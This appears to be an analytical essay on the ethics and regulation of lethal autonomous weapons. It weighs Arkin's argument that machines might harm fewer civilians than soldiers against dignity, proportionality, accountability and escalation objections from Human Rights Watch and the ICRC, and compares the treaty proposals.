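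In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin suggested that if robots obeyed the law better than soldiers, there might be a moral duty to use them. He compared this to Human Rights Watch's own support for precision-guided munitions in cities. A small guided warhead fired at one vehicle endangers fewer people nearby than a dozen unguided shells fired at the same street. But precision doesn't protect people in a vehicle targeted by mistake, and it may tempt an army to attack in a crowded street that it would never have shelled.

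Much of Arkin's case supports remote control equally well. The pilot of a remotely flown drone is in no danger either and can use the same sensors. Autonomy adds speed, freedom from human moods, and the ability to keep operating when jamming cuts the radio link.

Emotion also explains only some of the killing of civilians. Arkin reproduces a list of motives that includes revenge and recklessness, but also genocide, punishment of a population and strategic advantage. He writes that such thinking is alien to AI. That may be true, but leaders who want to punish a town can still use machines that don't share their motive.

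### What would count as better than a soldier

According to the Naval Postgraduate School, Arkin would call autonomous weapons a success if they made fewer mistakes than people. This standard is sensible but hard to apply. The Iraq survey does not provide a baseline, because it reports the share of soldiers who ever kicked a civilian, not the rate of wrongful attacks per engagement.

The comparison also has to use the same mix of engagements for soldiers and machines. Suppose that soldiers attack the wrong person 1% of the time in open country and 10% of the time in towns, while a machine does so 2% and 15% of the time. The machine is worse in both places. But if half of the soldiers' engagements are in towns and only 5% of the machine's are, the overall rates are 5.5% for the soldiers and 2.65% for the machine, so the machine appears to attack the wrong person about half as often.

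Even a fair comparison needs a lot of records. If the true error rates were 2% and 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 engagements by the machine and as many by soldiers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. For the tenfold gap in the thought experiment, about 500 each would be enough. For each engagement, someone would have to find out who the victim was. Researchers should also compare the machine with soldiers who have equally good sensors and software, since an army could buy those instead.

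No public field data come close to this. Arkin had tested his prototype only in simulation, and he listed recognising people who are out of the fight as an unsolved problem. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians. A good record in those conditions would be little evidence that a weapon can tell fighters from civilians.

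Some autonomous weapons may already be able to attack people. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman et al., 2024) cites a count of at least 24 models of loitering munition in 16 countries. The specifications of more than half suggest that they can track or attack individuals. One of them, Turkey's Kargu-2, was deployed on the battlefield in Libya. But governments and manufacturers are vague about whether anyone has used such modes without human oversight. In November 2026, A News reported that it was still often unclear from public information how far humans were involved in particular attacks.

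The lack of data does not show that the drone in the thought experiment is impossible. ICRAC, a group that campaigns for limits on military robots, raises the possibility in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* that a machine could sometimes tell targets apart as well as a person or better. Opponents of autonomous weapons who accept this need an argument that does not depend on the weapons making mistakes.

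### Death by algorithm

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) makes such an argument from human dignity, which it says would hold even for a weapon that made no errors. Every person has inherent worth, so anyone who kills must understand the value of a life and what its loss means. A machine cannot understand this because it isn't alive and cannot suffer. It registers a person as heat, shape or movement, and so treats them as an object. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) recounts that Christof Heyns, a UN human rights expert who raised the issue in 2013, called this "death by algorithm" and compared it to treating people as pests.

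Most people would accept that human beings have inherent worth and that today's machines don't understand it. It is less clear that a killing in war is wrong unless the killer considers the victim's worth. Soldiers may lawfully kill enemy soldiers at almost any time. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) acknowledges this and answers that soldiers keep a right not to die arbitrarily, unaccountably or inhumanely. But a gunner who shells a trench ten miles away doesn't consider the individual men in it, and few people think this alone violates their rights. *No Right To Mercy* (Zając, 2020) interprets the dignity argument as claiming that combatants have moral rights that the law of war does not give them. Sharkey (2018) lists other critics of relying on dignity.

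Human Rights Watch could reply that the gunner at least chose that trench at that moment, while the drone's commander does not know whom it will kill. That difference is real, but the ICRC insists that a human always makes the decision to launch, and a commander may think harder about the lives at stake before launching a drone than a gunner does before firing a shell.

The argument also seems to apply to more attacks than its supporters want. A drone that destroys a tank may kill three people, and its targeting takes even less account of them than it would of a soldier in the open, because it searches only for a tank. Yet Human Rights Watch and the ICRC would both allow some autonomous attacks on tanks. Heyns (2017) avoids part of the problem by limiting the argument to force against human beings, but tank crews are also human beings.

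The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) describes an aircraft that can be switched between remote control and autonomous flight. When it kills someone, only the person who set the switch knows whether the killing violated the victim's dignity. The article concedes that a hidden violation is still a violation, as with a peeping Tom who never gets caught.

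If soldiers would wrongly kill 100 people in a year and an autonomous drone would wrongly kill ten, anyone who rejects the drone only because of dignity has to justify 90 additional deaths. Dignity may still matter, but it is hard to believe that it matters enough to justify those deaths.

A related and stronger argument concerns compassion. Human Rights Watch argues that people naturally resist killing, and that this protects lives beyond what the law requires. Arkin cites a study of the Second World War in which only 15% of 400 American soldiers had fired at enemy positions. Historians have since questioned those figures. Arkin presents them as evidence of how hard it is to make people fight, while Human Rights Watch would probably see them as evidence of mercy. An error rate doesn't count the enemies whom a soldier could lawfully have shot but spared.

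### Judgments that depend on context

The drone in the thought experiment rarely misidentifies a target, but correct identification isn't enough to make an attack lawful. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose the drone recognises a tank beside a crowded bus. Destroying the tank might justify the risk to the passengers if the tank is about to shell a town, but not if it ran out of fuel a week ago and the front has moved on. The drone's camera could show the same scene in both cases.

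Surrender is hard to recognise for a similar reason. The ICRC points out that no single sign of it is legally agreed. France and Belgium regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a request to talk. A soldier laying down a rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. An army that used a swarm unable to recognise surrender might leave no survivors and so break the rule against denying quarter.

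The ICRC concludes that people must make these judgments, because nobody can reduce them to a formula. It seems right that no one can fully specify what "excessive" means. Human Rights Watch goes further and finds it implausible that a machine could ever make such judgments, but that is a forecast, and many such forecasts about AI have been wrong. A system could learn without a formula, by training on thousands of cases that military lawyers had judged. Testing it would be harder, because lawyers often disagree about what is excessive, so there would be no agreed answers to score it against.

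Arkin's best reply is that a weapon does not need all of a person's moral abilities if its commander uses it only in narrow circumstances. The commander can make the legal judgment in advance, as long as it will remain valid until the strike. The ICRC partly agrees, but says the commander must consider every strike the weapon could make, throughout the area and for as long as it is active. Judging all of these in advance may be feasible over an empty desert, but it is much less feasible for attacks on people, whose legal status can change within seconds.

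*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, adds that the law of war was designed around human capacities and limitations. A machine that fails less often might therefore still fail in ways the law was not designed to handle. But the law also requires armies to take feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm. If a commander could choose between soldiers and a drone that would kill a tenth as many civilians, that duty might be a reason to choose the drone.

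### Who answers for a wrongful death

The accountability objection is that nobody might be answerable for an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon. Criminal punishment normally requires a guilty mind, which a machine doesn't have, and the machine's operator may not have foreseen what it would do. Jones (2021), in *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped*, quotes the view that it would arguably be unfair to hold an operator responsible for a robot's unforeseeable actions. Human Rights Watch says that victims would also face legal obstacles if they sued the programmers.

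Arkin replies that a human must always bear responsibility, whether a scientist, an industrialist, a commander or a soldier. His reply does not identify the guilty person in a particular case, though that person is sometimes easy to find. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if the user cannot sufficiently understand and predict the weapon's effects. A commander could therefore be responsible for launching such a weapon, whatever it did next.

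The gap remains when the testers were honest, the commander understood the drone and it made its one mistake in 500. Probably nobody has committed a crime, but the same is true when a well-maintained missile goes off course. Humans who kill often escape punishment too. The US military disciplined 16 people over the attack on the hospital in Kunduz but brought no criminal charges. In the Iraq survey, 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian.

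A government could pay compensation for every wrongful death without requiring proof of fault, and keep recordings for outside investigators to examine. This would help victims' families, though it would not satisfy anyone who wanted someone punished. The objection seems to support better liability rules more than a ban.

### Wars, crowds and massacres

Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect autonomous weapons to make wars easier to start, even if civilian deaths are no higher than in conventional war. This effect gets worse as the weapons improve, so better engineering cannot remove it. If autonomous weapons cut civilian deaths per war by 40%, a two-thirds increase in the number of similar wars would cancel the gain. The researchers also fear that countries without such weapons would turn to terrorism because they could no longer deter an invader by killing its soldiers.

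Armoured vehicles, long-range missiles and remotely piloted drones also protect soldiers, and hardly anyone wants armies to give up armour to make governments more reluctant to go to war. This is a good reply, but it does not show that protecting soldiers has only a small effect on that reluctance, and nobody knows how many wars the fear of casualties has prevented.

The danger of repression is more specific to autonomy. A ruler who wants to shoot demonstrators needs police or soldiers who will obey, and they sometimes refuse. Human Rights Watch cites the philosopher Peter Asaro's warning that the mere threat of automated violence could keep people from protesting. Defenders of the weapons can answer that tyrants have usually found enough people willing to shoot and would ignore a treaty anyway. But a treaty that stopped other countries from making such weapons would at least make them harder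 for tyrants to buy.

Jones, writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against these weapons, makes a similar argument about mass killing. An army that buys twice as many rifles needs twice as many soldiers to fire them, but one person could launch thousands of drones. With facial recognition, the drones might select victims by apparent ethnicity. Jamming, nets and guns would stop some of them, but no city can protect every street that way.

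Accuracy does not protect against deliberate misuse, because someone planning a massacre would also want a drone that hits only its intended targets. Engineers could program the drone to refuse unlawful orders, but its owner could remove that part of the software.

### What to prohibit and what to study

The ICRC has recommended since 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would restrict the rest. Under its 2026 position, they could be used only against objects that are military by nature and only in places without civilians, with limits on area, duration and number of strikes. The ICRC also calls for effective supervision and a way to deactivate the weapon.

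Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 270 organisations it helped found, want a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people or lack "meaningful human control". The treaty would also cover policing, which the ICRC's paper leaves aside. Neither the coalition nor the ICRC wants to ban every autonomous weapon.

| Proposal | Attacks tanks in an empty desert | Attacks soldiers, with fewer errors than people make |
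|---|---|---|
| Arkin: research, with a moratorium on use until weapons meet legal standards | Allowed after the moratorium | Allowed after the moratorium, in narrow circumstances |
| ICRC | Allowed within strict limits | Prohibited |
| Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots | Allowed under meaningful human control | Prohibited |
| Ban on all autonomous weapons | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A ban on all autonomous weapons would most fully address the fear that they make war easier, but it would also take away the automatic guns that protect ships from missiles. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think that ideally nobody would have developed autonomous weapons, but that the time for a full ban has probably passed. They propose keeping a significant number of humans on the battlefield and publishing detailed reports on what the weapons do, without restricting basic AI research.

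Arkin doubts that anyone could enforce a ban, and recalls that Pope Innocent II banned the crossbow in 1139. The ICRC prefers the precedent of blinding lasers, which states prohibited before armies had used them in battle. That precedent supports acting early, as Human Rights Watch (2026) and its partners urged shortly before the Geneva conference ended without a mandate for a binding treaty. But an inspector can recognise a blinding laser more easily than a forbidden mode in a drone's software, so The Strategy Bridge's example of an aircraft with a hidden switch is a more serious problem for enforcing a ban than for the argument from dignity.

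Much of this research programme is compatible with prohibition. States need good tests to decide which weapons are predictable enough to allow. Engineers also have to make deactivation reliable, and to train an anti-tank drone to recognise people so that it can hold fire when they are nearby.

The conflict is sharpest over weapons that target people. Arkin wants research to establish whether these weapons would protect civilians before anyone bans them. The ICRC thinks a ban would be most effective before anyone has developed them, but then nobody would find out whether Arkin was right. If states wait for the research to finish, armies may by then have factories and trained units that they don't want to give up.

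Some opponents also worry that research makes the weapons respectable. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends emphasising the principle that only humans should make life-and-death decisions, because it is less open to "technological fixes". This is shrewd, since a campaign that relied on error rates could lose its case if target recognition improved. But no experiment could change a conclusion based on this principle, so people who hold it have little reason to support research that would make such weapons more accurate.

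A treaty could try to separate the two kinds of work. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits chemical weapons but allows research on protection against them. A treaty on autonomous weapons could allow software that detects people to spare them, and prohibit trials of weapons that use the same software to attack them. The difference might be a single line of code, so inspectors would need to read the software. Governments may not allow that. In 2023 the Pentagon would not even name a weapon that had gone through its senior review.
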